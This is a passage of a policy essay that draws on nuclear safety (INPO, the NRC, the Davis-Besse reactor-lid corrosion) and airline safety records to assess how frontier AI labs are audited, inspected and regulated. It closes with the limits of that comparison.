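People disagree about who deserves the credit. Devanney thinks INPO did far more than the NRC. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. POGO considered this a scandal. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the power companies' teams "the bulk of the credit".

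Experience alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly after about a decade, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. The average risk fell by 20% between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and most of the decline came later, which is consistent with reforms that took years to complete.

Luck probably explains some of the pattern, though it cannot explain why the average fell. Plants with unusually bad records tend to look better later even if nothing changes. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the safest plants did not get worse. But if every plant's true risk was falling, plants that had merely been lucky at first would show little change, which is roughly what happened.

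Changes of ownership came too late to explain the improvement up to 1991, and they account for at most part of the later progress. Power companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, mostly around 2001. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the unsold ones and found that safety improved after a sale, although Hausman says the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in such research and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to them in *Comment* (2019).

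Closures can raise average safety without making any plant safer. David and colleagues followed the same plants throughout, so closures matter little to their results, but closures probably improved the industry's later figures. Both reactors at Zion in Illinois, which had been among the ten riskiest before the accident, closed for good in 1998.

The evidence therefore supports the combination of peer inspection, insurance and regulation better than it supports INPO alone. In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, Blandford and May (2012) consider a strong, independent regulator necessary but not sufficient for nuclear safety. Self-policing without such a regulator has a poor record. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it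 "fundamentally flawed".

### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002 the owner of Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977, found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the steel over several years. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining and then the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

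The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant. Those at Davis-Besse saw acid deposits on the lid, but they did not know what the deposits could mean and did not fully report them. The agency considered the plant's owner a "good performer" and so inspected the plant less. The NRC asked similar plants to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February 2002.

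INPO didn't prevent the problem either. Its inspectors almost certainly visited while the corrosion was spreading, but outsiders can't easily check what they noticed because INPO keeps its grades confidential. The public learned of its report on the incident through a leak, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Blandford and May praise INPO's balance of privacy and openness. Privacy probably makes managers more candid, but it also makes INPO's failures hard to study.

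An official task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on earlier warnings. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff knew this kind of cracking would happen eventually but expected to see it at older plants first. Relying on other plants' experience in this way is risky because the first plant to have a problem gets no warning.

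### What AI labs have and what they lack

| | Nuclear operators | AI labs in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry safety body | INPO, which every operator has joined | Frontier Model Forum, which includes the three leading labs but not all their rivals |
| Inspection by peers | Every two years | One published exchange of model tests, in 2025 |
| Grades | Private, based on full access | Public, based mostly on published documents |
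| Pressure among chief executives | Yearly meeting to hear all grades | No equivalent |
| Insurance | Premiums depend on grades | No equivalent |
| Regulator | Licenses plants and can close them | State and EU rules, but no American licence |
| Resident inspectors | At every plant | Promised by Anthropic |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds safety research and writes guides to good practice. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models, much as INPO shares information on its private website. But the Forum has announced no inspections or grades, so a careless member faces little pressure from the others.

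Outside testing is more developed, but labs control much of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a lab shares private information, it negotiates a separate contract and can influence what the testers examine and publish. The paper proposes four levels of audit. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The paper recommends that the leading labs soon reach the next level, where auditors have more access to private information and review the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

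Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A lab that pays for its own audit has a reason to pick a lenient auditor, whereas a nuclear company cannot choose who inspects it. Critics point out that INPO has its own conflict of interest, because the companies it inspects fund it. Independent auditors still suit AI better than peer inspectors do, since an inspector on loan from a rival lab would see valuable secrets.

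Resident evaluators may be the quickest part to add, since Anthropic has already promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Davis-Besse suggests that, as well as access, evaluators need to know which signs are dangerous and to report to someone who can act.

The largest differences between AI labs and nuclear operators are in insurance and in having a regulator with the power to stop work. Insurers have been asking to exclude AI risks from their policies, so for now they are more likely to withdraw from the field than to police it. A lab that ignores an evaluator's warning also has no federal licence to lose. Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO for more than two years, even though it had both an insurer and a regulator to worry about.

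Even the nuclear arrangement may not last. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a meeting of former NRC commissioners and senior staff, who feared that the White House was undermining the agency's independence. One participant said that some reactor start-ups disdained INPO and refused to join it. Newer AI companies could easily refuse to join any body that the leading labs set up.

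### Airlines

Airlines compete for the same passengers, so in that respect they are closer to the labs. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures their safety by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will be killed:

death risk per flight = sum over all crashes of the share of passengers killed / number of flights

Barnett's *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (2010) counted a crash that kills half the passengers as half a crash. It put the risk of death between 2000 and 2007 at about 1 in 14 million in rich countries, 1 in 2 million in more advanced developing countries, and 1 in 800,000 in the poorest. It found little sign of real differences within each group. For example, established airlines in one rich country were not measurably safer than those in another.

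The pattern resembles the one described by the view that the three leading labs are much the same and the main divide is between them and everyone else. Airlines in rich countries mostly fly the same few makes of aircraft, train pilots to similar standards and learn from the same public accident reports. This shared system has become much safer. The Oil Spill Commission's figures imply that accidents per flight fell at least thirtyfold between the 1950s and 1991.

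The airlines could still differ in safety, because fatal crashes are too rare to reveal a difference. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year for ten years, and any fatal crash kills everyone on board. At a risk of 1 in 14 million per flight, it has a 49% chance of no fatal crash. An airline twice as dangerous has a 24% chance. A decade without one is therefore only about twice as likely for the safer airline, so it is weak evidence of which airline is safer. AI labs have an even shorter record and no agreed count of near misses, so we can infer very little about which lab is safest from the absence of a catastrophe.

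### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1979 most nuclear companies had a monopoly in their own territory, so one could teach another how to avoid shutdowns without losing customers. An AI lab that explains how it made a model more reliable may help a competitor sell a better product. Airlines share safety lessons even though they compete, but an airline gains little advantage from another's accident report. The Oil Spill Commission expected secrecy and competition law to complicate an equivalent of INPO for oil companies, and both would be harder problems for AI labs.

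Reactors also change slowly. David and colleagues could follow the same reactors for 16 years, and an inspector returning after two years would find the same reactor. At OpenAI's recent pace, a lab could replace its leading model two or three times between INPO-style visits. Brundage and colleagues propose periodically auditing aspects of a lab that change slowly, such as governance, monitoring models continuously, and treating an audit's conclusions as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

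Common practices can also spread a mistake. French reactors are much more standardised than American ones, and in 2022, after finding cracks in the pipes of one design, Électricité de France had 12 of its 56 reactors out of service for checks or repairs. The Oil Spill Commission had praised American aviation for letting manufacturers' engineers approve technical data on the regulator's behalf. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft belonging to different airlines crashed because of the same faulty control system, killing 346 people, and investigators criticised how much of the approval work the regulator had left to Boeing. Similar labs already share some risks. If they all relied on the same few auditors, a danger those auditors did not know how to test for could go undetected at every lab.
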